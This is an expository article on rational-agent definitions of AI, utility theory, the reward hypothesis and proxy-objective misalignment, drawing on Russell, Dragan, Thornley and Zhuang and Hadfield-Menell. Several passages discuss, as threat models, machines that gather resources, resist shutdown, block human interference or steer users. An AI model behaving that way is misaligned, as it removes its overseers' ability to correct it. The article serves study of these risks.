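# Rational-agent models of AI and what they assume about people

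## How AI textbooks define a rational agent, and where people come in

In artificial intelligence (AI), a rational agent is a machine or program that picks, from the actions open to it, the one with the best expected result, measured by an objective that its designers supply. Much of the field rests on this definition, from route planners to game-playing programs. The definition covers the machine and its surroundings but leaves out people, even though they have to state the objective or, where the machine learns its goal by watching them, reveal it through their behaviour. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, both of the University of California, Berkeley, regard this gap as a fault in the definition. A leading textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), now partly reflects their view. It widened its definition to include an agent that may be uncertain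 about the true objectives of the people it works for.

### From Aristotle to the textbook

The idea is much older than computers. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the modern definition back to Aristotle, who wrote that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means." A person who deliberates takes the end as settled and looks for the easiest and best way to reach it. In the seventeenth century the theologian Antoine Arnauld brought in uncertainty. He proposed weighting the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability and choosing the action with the highest average. In the eighteenth century the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli replaced money in this average with utility, the worth of an outcome to the person who receives it, so that the same hundred coins can count for more to a pauper than to a banker. Two centuries later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern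 derived the rule from axioms about consistent preferences.

In Aristotle's and Bernoulli's accounts, a person chooses how to pursue their own goal. AI researchers applied the theory to machines, which choose how to pursue somebody else's goal.

Russell and Norvig sort historical definitions of AI by whether the standard is human performance or rationality, and whether it applies to thought or behaviour. Alan Turing's test sets a standard of human behaviour, since a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's. Under the rational-agent approach, a machine should act to achieve the best outcome or, when outcomes are uncertain, the best expected outcome. Russell and Norvig give two reasons why this approach prevailed. It is more general than a standard of correct reasoning, because some rational actions, such as jerking a hand back from a hot stove, involve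 no reasoning. Rationality also has an exact mathematical definition, from which engineers can often derive designs that provably meet it. This is hardly possible when the aim is to imitate people. Another textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), also centres on the agent and defines AI as the study of intelligent computational agents.

### The formal problem and a worked example

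An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Russell applies the term to people, robots, corporations and thermostats. A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each situation. To define which policy is best, textbooks model the agent's decision problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts.

Take a robot that fetches coffee for an office worker. From the kitchen it can go through a crowded hallway, which takes one move, or round by an empty back corridor, which takes five. In the hallway there is one chance in ten that somebody bumps into it and the coffee spills. The five parts of the MDP are then:

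- the states: where the robot is, and whether the coffee is still in the cup;
- the actions: the moves it can make from each place;
- the transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action leads from one state to another, here 0.9 for a safe passage through the hallway and 0.1 for a spill;
- the reward function, which gives a number to each step of behaviour: say 10 for delivering the coffee, −20 for spilling it and 0 for anything else;
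- the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, written γ, that makes later rewards count for less. Here it is 0.9.

If r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ for the second and so on, the robot's task is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discounted sum serves as the utility of each way things can go. A utility function gives a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Safe delivery through the hallway has utility 10, and a spill has −20. The back corridor brings four moves with no reward and then 10 on the fifth, which comes to 10 × 0.9⁴, or 6.56. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

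- hallway: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- back corridor: 1 × 6.56 = 6.56

The rational policy is to take the hallway, but only by a small margin. The corridor becomes the better route if the penalty for a spill exceeds about 24.4. If the office worker's true penalty is 30, for example, the hallway is worth only 6. The choice depends just as much on the discount factor. If it is raised to 0.95, meaning that she minds waiting less, the corridor is worth 8.15. A robot given the wrong numbers can do the arithmetic correctly and still take the wrong route.

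Russell and Norvig qualify this standard because no machine can always compute the exactly optimal action in a complex environment. They therefore also discuss limited rationality, which means acting well when there is too little time to do all the computation one might like. In a footnote, they make the corresponding point about people, conceding that human decisions "are not always mathematically perfect".

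### The objective as an input

The main families of AI methods differ in how they find good actions. In each of them the measure of "good" comes from outside.

| Method | What people supply | What the algorithm returns |
|---|---|---|
| Search | a starting point, the possible actions, a cost function and a test for the goal | the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches the goal |
| Planning | a description of what each action does, and a goal condition | a plan that makes the condition true |
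| Solving an MDP | states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor | a policy with the highest expected discounted reward |
| Reinforcement learning | a reward function and a discount factor | a policy for the same target, learned by trial and error |

A navigation program that looks for the quickest route is an example of search, with travel time as the quantity to minimize. In reinforcement learning, the objective also comes from the designer, who decides before the first trial how events turn into rewards. The program starts without knowing which actions earn rewards, and finds out by learning from experience how its surroundings respond.

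Russell points out that other disciplines also optimise an objective. Control theorists minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise an expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. He calls the AI version the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it.

More elaborate versions of the formal problem do not automatically include people. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the state directly and has to estimate it from observations. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a paper about robots that help people, starts with the usual definition of a POMDP, which has seven parts: states, actions, observations, transition probabilities, observation probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. None of these is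 a person, so the paper needs another model to add one.

The omission doesn't matter for tasks that come with their own objective, because no one's wishes need interpreting. The rules of chess define what counts as winning, and the problem of finding the shortest path between two points on a map specifies what to minimize.

### Where people come in

Dragan, a roboticist, addresses this omission in "Putting the Human into the AI Equation", her essay in Brockman's collection *Possible Minds* (2019). She argues that people "will have to formally enter the AI problem definition somewhere", because an AI in the real world must interact with people and reason about them.

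Two years earlier, Dragan (2017) had made a similar case in *The Future of AI Needs to Have More People in it*, which called for a new definition of AI that explicitly takes people into account. She wrote that much of the field's work had consisted of building agents that optimise a given reward function. Clark (2017), in a post of the same title, quotes her complaint that self-driving cars handled pedestrians as moving obstacles, just like rolling balls and plastic bags in the wind. The coffee example treats the colleagues in the hallway the same way, representing them only by the number 0.1. A modeller can make that number depend on the hour or on the robot's speed, but this still treats the colleagues as part of the surroundings, like the slope of the floor, even though a colleague, unlike a ball, can see the robot coming and decide whether to step aside.

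In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Anca Dragan described two ways that people change a robot's problem. First, the robot no longer acts alone. If it goes to the cafeteria for a coffee, other people will be reaching for things in the same space. Second, the objective changes. A programmer can specify a task in the laboratory, but in a home the robot should satisfy the preferences of the person who lives there, including how she wants the house cleaned and how close the robot may come to her. Dragan also described a partial fix that keeps the formal framework but expands the state to include what the person perceives and thinks. She added that the mathematics for this is very hard to write.

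Enlarging the state in this way does not explain where the reward function comes from. The formal problem depends on people in two roles for its reward function, but it does not represent them in either role.

One role people play is that of author, since somebody chose the values 10, −20 and 0.9. Dragan told Conn, in *Anca Dragan Interview* (2017), that the field had always defined agents as maximisers of expected utility and had taken the utility as known, assuming that some person would know exactly what to specify. In her experience, people are bad at this, including AI experts, and optimising what they specify sometimes produces unpleasant surprises.

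The other role is demonstrator. If the office worker cannot put numbers on spills and delays, a designer may let the robot watch her fetch her own coffee and infer a reward function that would explain her choices. This is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Suppose she always takes the back corridor. If she is solving the same decision problem as the robot, and solving it perfectly, her penalty for a spill must be at least 24.4. But if she overestimates the danger and believes that three in ten trips through the hallway end in a collision, she may avoid the hallway even if she hardly minds a spill. A penalty of 1.5, about a sixteenth of the first estimate, is then enough to explain the same route.

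The two estimates differ in their human model, the assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does. According to Dragan, roboticists had defined learning from demonstration on the assumption that people can give perfect demonstrations. The psychologist Tom Griffiths, in the essay before hers in Brockman, makes the more general point that systems need good models of how people behave to infer well what people want.

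### What the fourth edition changed

Russell and Norvig meet Dragan's call by changing the definition itself. In Section 1.1.5 of *Artificial Intelligence*, they restate the field's aim as building machines that pursue people's objectives but treat those objectives as uncertain, because people cannot transfer them to a machine perfectly. Dragan is one of the book's contributing writers.

The methods have changed less than the definition. Three sections cover the new subject: section 16.7, "Unknown Preferences", at the end of the chapter on simple decisions; section 22.6, on inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a task from an expert's example; and section 26.8, "Humans and Robots", in the robotics chapter. Going by the page numbers in the table of contents, they take up about fourteen pages of a main text of just over a thousand. Chapters 3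 to 6, on search, games and constraint problems, chapter 11 on planning, chapter 17 on MDPs and nearly all of chapter 22 on reinforcement learning still present methods that start from a goal, cost function or reward that somebody has supplied.

This arrangement is defensible because an agent that is unsure which of several objectives is right still needs the same search and planning algorithms to work out what would serve each of them. However, a student who reads only those chapters will in practice learn the older definition.

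The fourth edition, which Pearson published in April 2020, is still the current one. Russell and Norvig (2024), which Pearson dates to July 2024, is a Global Edition of the fourth edition. Its section numbers differ, with unknown preferences in section 15.7 and inverse reinforcement learning in section 23.6.

### Four assumptions about people

A designer who leaves people out of the formal problem still makes assumptions about them. The standard model and the practice of learning goals from behaviour together involve four such assumptions.

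1. *A single utility function exists.* One number per outcome captures what the office worker wants, so that spills, delays and everything else she cares about trade off against one another on one scale.
2. *The objective is known.* The designer can write that function down, completely and correctly, before the machine starts work.
3. *Behaviour reveals goals apart from random error.* The person mostly does what serves her goals, and her lapses scatter like noise. A steady habit, or a lasting false belief about the hallway, would break this assumption, because it pushes her choices in the same direction every time.
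4. *Preferences stay fixed.* The function that was right when the designer wrote it, or when the robot watched, is still right when the robot acts, and the robot's own actions do not alter it.

These assumptions can fail separately. The office worker may have a definite utility function that nobody has managed to write down, in which case only the second assumption is false. The textbook's revised definition addresses this case. The third assumption matters only when a machine learns from what people do, so a designer who writes the reward function by hand can ignore it. The other three assumptions all presuppose the first. If no single function describes what a person wants, there is nothing for the designer to know or for the robot to infer.

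## Must a rational agent maximise expected utility?

The assumption that one utility function captures what a person wants usually rests on a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. They started from comparisons between options and derived numerical utilities from them. The theorem covers only agents whose comparisons satisfy four axioms. It does not establish whether people satisfy the axioms, whether anybody ought to, or whether advanced machines will.

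### The axioms and the theorem

The options in the theorem are lotteries. A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a known probability, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y. If it also weakly prefers Y to X, it is indifferent between the two; if not, it strictly prefers X. For all lotteries X, Y and Z, the axioms are:

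1. *Completeness.* The agent weakly prefers X to Y, or Y to X, or both.
2. *Transitivity.* If it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
3. *Independence.* It weakly prefers X to Y exactly when it weakly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
4. *Continuity.* If it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there is some p at which it is indifferent between Y and pX + (1 − p)Z.

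Independence is the least obvious of the four. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains it with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. The first gives an apple on heads, the second gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Somebody who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads, because the coins differ only in the fruit.

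Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

For the office worker who wants coffee, the best outcome, prompt coffee, has utility 1 and the worst, a spill, has utility 0. Completeness and transitivity ensure that late coffee ranks between them. Continuity guarantees a probability p at which she is indifferent between late coffee for certain and a gamble that brings prompt coffee with probability p and a spill otherwise. This break-even probability is the utility of late coffee. Independence lets her substitute the gamble for late coffee inside any larger lottery, so every lottery reduces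 to a single chance of the best outcome against the worst. The robot's reward numbers were 10 for prompt coffee, −20 for a spill and 6.56 for late coffee. On the new scale, late coffee has utility 26.56/30, or about 0.885. The hallway offers a 0.9 chance of safe passage, which is slightly better, so the robot takes the hallway, as before.

The theorem shows that a utility function can represent preferences that meet certain conditions. Many writers go further and claim that rationality requires such preferences. In AI safety, the claim is often instead a forecast that sufficiently capable machines will come to have them, whatever their designers intended. The forecast matters because researchers have argued that a machine with a utility function would tend to gather resources and resist being switched off.

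The theorem contains nothing about losses or intelligence, so neither the requirement nor the forecast follows from it. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that AI safety writers had for years cited "coherence theorems" to supply the missing argument. These writers claimed that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley found that none of the theorems they cited proves this. Leonard Savage's theorem derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, but it too starts from axioms and contains nothing about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that some bettors will accept bets that are certain to lose them money, but they restrict only the bettors' beliefs, not their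 preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the outset.

### Completeness and the two careers

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This can seem too weak to dispute, because an agent that faces two options has to pick one.

Suppose a person is choosing between a career as a lawyer, A, and a career as a music teacher, B. She thinks hard about both and can't rank either above the other. Now let A+ be the same legal career with 500 dollars a year more. She prefers A+ to A. If she were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would require her to prefer A+ to B as well, since any improvement breaks a tie. But an extra 500 dollars a year doesn't settle her choice, and she still can't rank A+ against B. So she is not indifferent between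 A and B. She has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

His own examples show the same contrast. One extra bill settles a choice between two pots of ten-dollar bills, but it may not settle a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album.

A machine that learns from behaviour could easily miss a gap in someone's preferences. If the woman tosses a coin and becomes a lawyer, the machine observes only that she chose A. Even a long series of choices, split evenly between A and B, would look like indifference. To detect the gap, the machine would also need data on how she chooses between A+ and B.

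A defender of completeness can answer that someone who seems unable to rank two options does have a ranking and hasn't worked it out yet. But the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so in some conflicts there is no correct weighting to discover. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) concludes from Berlin's view that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. That follows if Berlin is right, but other philosophers dispute his pluralism.

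In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite behavioural experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as showing that people's actual preferences are incomplete. They conclude that a utility function at best approximates what a person prefers. Their example is someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

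Decision theory can do without the completeness axiom. The mathematician Robert Aumann criticised it for demanding too much of people, and in 1962 he published a utility theory that leaves it out. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many decision theorists now accept that rationality doesn't require completeness. They ask only that a person's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that one could fill in the gaps without creating a contradiction. Her preferences about the two careers pass this test, because she could come to rank both versions of the legal career above teaching, or both below it, without contradiction.

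Spizzirri doubts that a machine gains much from leaving gaps in its preferences. A program can keep several objectives separate and list the options that no other option beats on every count, but to act it must still pick one. It must then apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. He regards arbitrary choice as giving up on alignment with human values. This seems too quick, because a machine that picks at random between A and B never picks an option that the woman considers worse than the other. A series of arbitrary choices is more worrying, and the main argument for completeness relies on such a series.

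### The money pump

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the argument in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson developed it in a book of 2022. It is called a money pump because a trader could use such swaps to drain value from the agent. Applied to the two careers, it has these steps:

1. The woman prefers A+ to A, and can rank neither of them against B.
2. Rationality permits her to swap what she has for something else unless she strictly prefers what she has.
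3. She holds an offer of A+. A recruiter proposes B in exchange, and she may accept.
4. The recruiter then proposes A in exchange for B, and again she may accept.
5. She now has A, although she could have kept A+, which she prefers. She knew from the start which swaps the recruiter would propose.
6. If preferences permit a fully informed agent to end up with something it likes less than what it began with, those preferences are irrational.

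Complete preferences would have protected her. If she had been indifferent between A and B, she would have strictly preferred A+ to B and refused the first swap.

But her preferences only permit the loss, since she can decline either swap without acting against any of them. By contrast, a person who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A always prefers another item to the one he has. He will pay a little for each swap until he is back where he started, with less money.

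Thornley turns this into a general rule that an agent should never choose an option strictly worse than one it previously turned down. The woman has given up A+, so she refuses A and stays with B. She loses nothing by her own standards, because she does not prefer A to B.

Thornley proves that the rule can never force her to take something she disprefers, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she can take X now, or wait and then choose between Y and Z. For the rule to do harm, it would have to forbid Y because Y is worse than X, and leave her with Z even though Z is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is then also worse than X. She would have foreseen that both options were worse than X, and taken X instead of waiting. If she did not know the offers in advance, she might lose out, but because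 she lacked information, not because of her preferences.

Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability excludes the rule. On this principle, what is rational at a given point depends only on the options still reachable from there. The woman holding B can no longer get A+, so A+ should not affect whether she accepts A. The dispute about whether rationality requires completeness is therefore about whether a lost option can be a reason for a present choice. Thornley takes no side on that. He argues only about the forecast, for which it's enough that an agent could have gaps, follow the rule and never suffer the loss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and count the rule's success as evidence against separability. They also report that in 2023 Sami Petersen worked out a formal choice rule that makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable to money pumps.

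One drawback of the rule is that the agent must remember what it has passed up. Another is that its preferences are harder to infer from its behaviour. The woman who once held A+ refuses to exchange B for A, while somebody with identical preferences who started with B might accept.

The rest of the case for expected utility also depends on completeness. Thornley notes that Gustafsson also has money pumps for the other three axioms, but that each of them works only against an agent without preferential gaps. Thornley suspects that older, less careful versions also fail without this assumption, but he hasn't shown it.

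Even if the arguments worked, a capable machine might have good reasons not to maximise expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Adam Bales, who argued in 2023 that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have drawbacks and bring only limited benefits. They also cite Modibo Camara, who showed that an agent can work out choices that satisfy the axioms in a reasonable time for some simple classes of utility function, but has to settle for approximation for a large class of others. For instance, somebody might want a road network that allows a tour of every city below a certain cost, and even checking whether a network has this property can take an impractical amount of computation.

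These replies refute the claim that exploitation must force every capable machine to have complete preferences. But they don't show that engineers will build machines with incomplete ones, and a designer who supplies a reward function has already specified complete preferences.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different problem for the forecast in 2018. He assumed for the sake of argument that advanced machines will look like expected utility maximisers, and asked what anyone could predict from that. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, condenses his argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So a system can maximise a utility function without pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense.

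The first premise has a short proof. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history in which the agent does what the policy prescribes at each step, and 0 to every other history. Following the policy then guarantees a utility of 1, the highest possible. A robot that carries coffee in circles all day and a robot that never moves both maximise functions of this kind.

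This seems to clash with the result that no utility function can represent an agent with preferential gaps, but the two results rest on different definitions of an outcome. In the career example, A is the same outcome however the woman came by it, and the axioms cover every comparison she might have to make. Shah's construction only has to account for what the agent actually does, and it treats each path as a separate outcome, so "A, after giving up A+ and then B" differs from "A from the start". A person who goes through both swaps may have reached the history she rates highest. In that case the money pump doesn't show that she is irrational, and neither would endless paid swaps in a circle.

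Restricting the utility function makes the framework predictive again. If utility depends only on the final state of the world, and money matters, then paying to go round in a circle is a loss. The theorem doesn't justify this restriction, but training can, because engineers usually score a system on its results, and a policy that wastes effort going in circles scores badly. That is a good reason to expect goal-directed machines, but it comes from how people build them and doesn't depend on any theorem about utility.

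Shah's critics mostly dispute what follows from his argument. *Comment on Coherence arguments* grants that his reasoning is technically sound, but adds that whenever it is useful to model a system as a utility maximiser, the system's behaviour will also seem goal-directed. The function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot does is not useful in this way, because one must already know the robot's behaviour to write the function down. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments still identify a pressure on advanced AI to become goal-directed. This pressure does not guarantee that advanced AI will become goal-directed, and its strength depends on the system and its training.

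The same difficulty arises when machines are used to infer what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible explanation is that she values an apple more than an orange. A utility function that assigns 1 to buying exactly ten apples and then two oranges fits her behaviour equally well, but it doesn't help predict what she will buy next week. Inferring goals from behaviour therefore requires limiting which functions are considered, and in reinforcement learning the usual restriction is to reward functions.

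### What a reward function adds

A reward function restricts the utility of a history to a discounted sum of the rewards at each step. Researchers usually also assume that the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the agent's current situation and action. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of such a reward. This is known as the reward hypothesis.

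Bowling and colleagues worked out what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories and over lotteries between them. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, a reward exists in the loose sense that each step earns the change in utility it brings about. But the agent may need to remember everything that has happened so far to compute that change. A Markov reward exists only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference.

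Let t be a single step, and let A and B be two ways in which things might go on from there. Write t·A for the history in which t happens first and A follows. In terms of utility, the fifth axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that acts as the discount factor for that step. Putting the same step in front of both histories may shrink the difference between them, but may never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward function and a discount for each step reproduce them exactly. The discount may vary from step to step, unlike the constant 0.9 in the coffee example.

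Preferences about promises can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose the office worker prefers coffee to tea, but would rather have tea if the robot has promised it, because she wants the robot to keep its word. Let t be the promise, A bringing tea and B bringing coffee. She prefers B to A without t, but A to B when t comes first. Multiplying a negative difference in value by a discount between 0 and 1 cannot make it positive. The designer can fix this by adding to the state a record of whether a promise is outstanding, provided they think of it in time.

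Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had earlier examined the hypothesis in terms of tasks. They imagined a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. Alice may define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths Bob might take. They proved that each definition allows tasks that no Markov reward function can express. One such task is to walk across a grid always in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

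An office version of their simplest example shows why. A robot serves drinks at two meetings, and a worker wants coffee at one and tea at the other, in either order. The state records only which meeting it is. For "coffee, then tea" to be optimal, the reward must make coffee a best choice at the first meeting and tea a best choice at the second. For "tea, then coffee" to be optimal as well, both drinks must be best choices at both meetings. But then serving coffee twice is also optimal, which the worker did not want. Here too, the remedy is to include in the state what the robot served earlier.

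For small, finite problems, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They also show that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward function works in all of them, so Alice may need to know in advance exactly where Bob will operate. To see how common inexpressible tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, using environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function that would make exactly those policies optimal. The share of sets that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. The experiment doesn't show how often a real designer would run into the problem, because random sets of policies are not a sample of what people want.

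People have some goals that conflict with the older axioms. Suppose the company wants the robot to bring as much value as possible while spilling on no more than 5 per cent of trips on average. Plan X brings a value of 7 with spills on 4 per cent of trips, and plan Y brings 10 with spills on 8 per cent. The company prefers X, since Y breaks the limit. Now let a coin decide each day between the plan and leaving the robot switched off, which brings no value and no spills. On average, X now brings 3.5 with spills at 2 per cent, and Y brings 5 with spills at 4 per cent. Both are within the limit, so the company prefers Y. Adding the same coin toss to both plans has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Safety limits are often constraints on an average, and Bowling and colleagues use an example of this form to show that goals with such constraints can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

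Risk aversion is also a problem for Markov rewards. In another of their examples, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1 itself. If it cares enough about a steady total, it should always choose the opposite of what it has just received, which it can do only if the state contains the earlier result. The 2021 work offered counterexamples, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) derives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express the three kinds of task named in its title.

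Bowling and colleagues distinguish a person's goal from the behaviour by which she pursues it. Her preferences may satisfy all five axioms even if she acts on them badly, so people's failures to act rationally do not by themselves count against the reward hypothesis. They also extend their theorem to cases where a designer holds the preferences and a machine acts on them. The axioms then apply to what the designer wants, judged by what the designer observes.

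Three members of the 2021 team, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, drew a moderate conclusion from this work in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They list three habits of thought in the field: modelling environments in detail without a standard model of an agent, treating learning as the search for a solution after which it can stop, and assuming that rewards can express every goal. They would abandon the first two. They would keep the third, the reward hypothesis, but handle it with more care, and they concede that "dogma" is a harsh name for what Sutton offered as a hypothesis. They argue that anyone who writes down a reward function forces the goal to obey all five axioms, including completeness, and should know what this gives up. For example, a walk on the beach and a good breakfast must be valued on the same scale.

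Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several other ways to write down a goal, including rewards with more than one component, utilities given as intervals, and logical formulas about the order of events. They also acknowledge that the main advantage of the ordinary reward function is that it is compact. A full list of a person's comparisons would be enormous and give a machine hardly any guidance in a new situation.

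How much harm the approximation does depends on the task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that people are usually willing to trade one value off against another within a narrow context, and an office worker can probably say how many minutes' delay is worth accepting to avoid a spill. But a career-advice program that must give every career a number will rank law against music teaching even though the person asking has not, and they warn that such a system might steer her towards whichever career scored higher.

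## The assumption that the objective is known

Even if one utility function captures what a person wants, somebody has to specify it for the machine. The standard model assumes that designers can do this completely and correctly before the machine starts work. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, challenged this assumption in *Science* in 1960. He warned that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt need to be sure that the purpose they gave it is the purpose they really have. Stuart Russell developed this warning into an argument against the standard model in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and then in his 2022 essay.

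### Russell's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A machine built on the standard model pursues a fixed objective that people have put into it.
2. Outside artificial settings such as a Go board, people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly.
3. The more capable the machine, the more fully it achieves its stated objective, at the expense of whatever that objective leaves out. It may also acquire resources and block attempts to interfere, because both help it succeed.
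4. It is not rational for people to deploy a machine that pursues a fixed objective if there is a significant chance that this objective differs from their own.

It follows that people should not build capable machines for the real world in this way. The premises don't assume that the machine is conscious or invents its own goals. Russell thinks a highly competent machine and people who state their preferences imperfectly are enough to cause catastrophe.

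In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a shorter statement of the case, Russell traces the mistake to a definition of intelligence that AI borrowed from people. It makes sense to call a person intelligent for achieving her own objectives, since she is entitled to pursue them, but a machine has no such entitlement. Russell therefore prefers the definition his textbook adopted in 2020, which rests on the same idea as the three principles in *Human Compatible*. The standard model remains as a special case for tasks such as chess.

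In the 1980s AI researchers accepted that a machine could not know the state of the world or the effects of its actions for certain, and they adopted probability theory to deal with this. Russell also finds it odd that they went on assuming the machine knew the objective perfectly. Some of them were working on programs to recommend medical treatments, where the right choice depends on what patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers want, and no program knows that at the outset. Russell says it is not at all clear why they overlooked this. Replacing an uncertain objective with its average is harmless only when the machine can learn nothing more about the objective, but a medical program can learn more by asking people what they want.

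The third premise needs the most support, because many errors in an objective do little damage. The coffee robot assumed a spill penalty of 20. If the office worker's true penalty is 30, the robot's choice of the hallway leaves her only 0.56 worse off, on a scale where a prompt coffee is worth 10. Russell needs a reason to expect the damage to grow as machines become more capable.

### Why an omitted goal suffers

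*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so not every combination of attributes is feasible. The designer gives the machine a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps increasing the proxy's value for as long as it can.

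Suppose the machine divides ten units of a resource between two attributes, starting with two units in a and eight in b. The person's true utility is √a + √b, so she values both, and each extra unit of either is worth less to her than the one before. The designer tells the machine only to raise a.

| a | b | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
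| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Under the incomplete objective, the person gains until the split is even, then starts to lose, and is back where she began when a reaches 8. She loses 0.84 from the last unit alone, because the last unit of b is the one she values most. The machine drains b rather than leaving it alone, because that is where the remaining units are.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens in general. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would improve the machine's score, so it would not have settled.

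In the table the loss stops at 3.16 because b cannot fall below zero. A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. Optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true of every continuous, increasing proxy exactly when, for each level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact. Roughly, compactness means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns ensure compactness if three things hold: the value of an extra unit of each attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero; utility and resource use are both sums over the separate attributes; and the resources needed for a unit never fall below some positive amount.

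Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but can include only two of the four in the proxy objective that the system optimizes. Whichever two the designer picks, the designer's true utility ends up below its starting level.

These results support Russell's third premise, under conditions that not every machine meets. A chess program cannot take resources from anything its owner cares about, and a robot that stops after one cup of coffee never reaches the extremes. The table also shows how success with a weak machine can mislead. A machine that could raise *a* only to 5 would look excellent, and its owner might then give the same objective to a stronger machine.

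Two remedies follow from the model. One is to forbid the machine to change any attribute that the proxy leaves out, so that every gain on the proxy is a real gain. But a designer who cannot list those attributes will find it hard to protect them. The rule can also prevent useful work. In the ten-unit example, the machine would have to stay at its starting point, because a can increase only if b decreases.

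The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy as the machine works, so that at each stage it includes the attributes that matter most to her at the margin. At the start of the example that is a, because an extra unit of a is worth about twice as much as an extra unit of b. At an even split the two are worth the same, and she should stop the machine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions bring steady improvement if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. The machine must also not hinder her revisions. If it may waste resources, switching it off at once gives the best worst-case guarantee.

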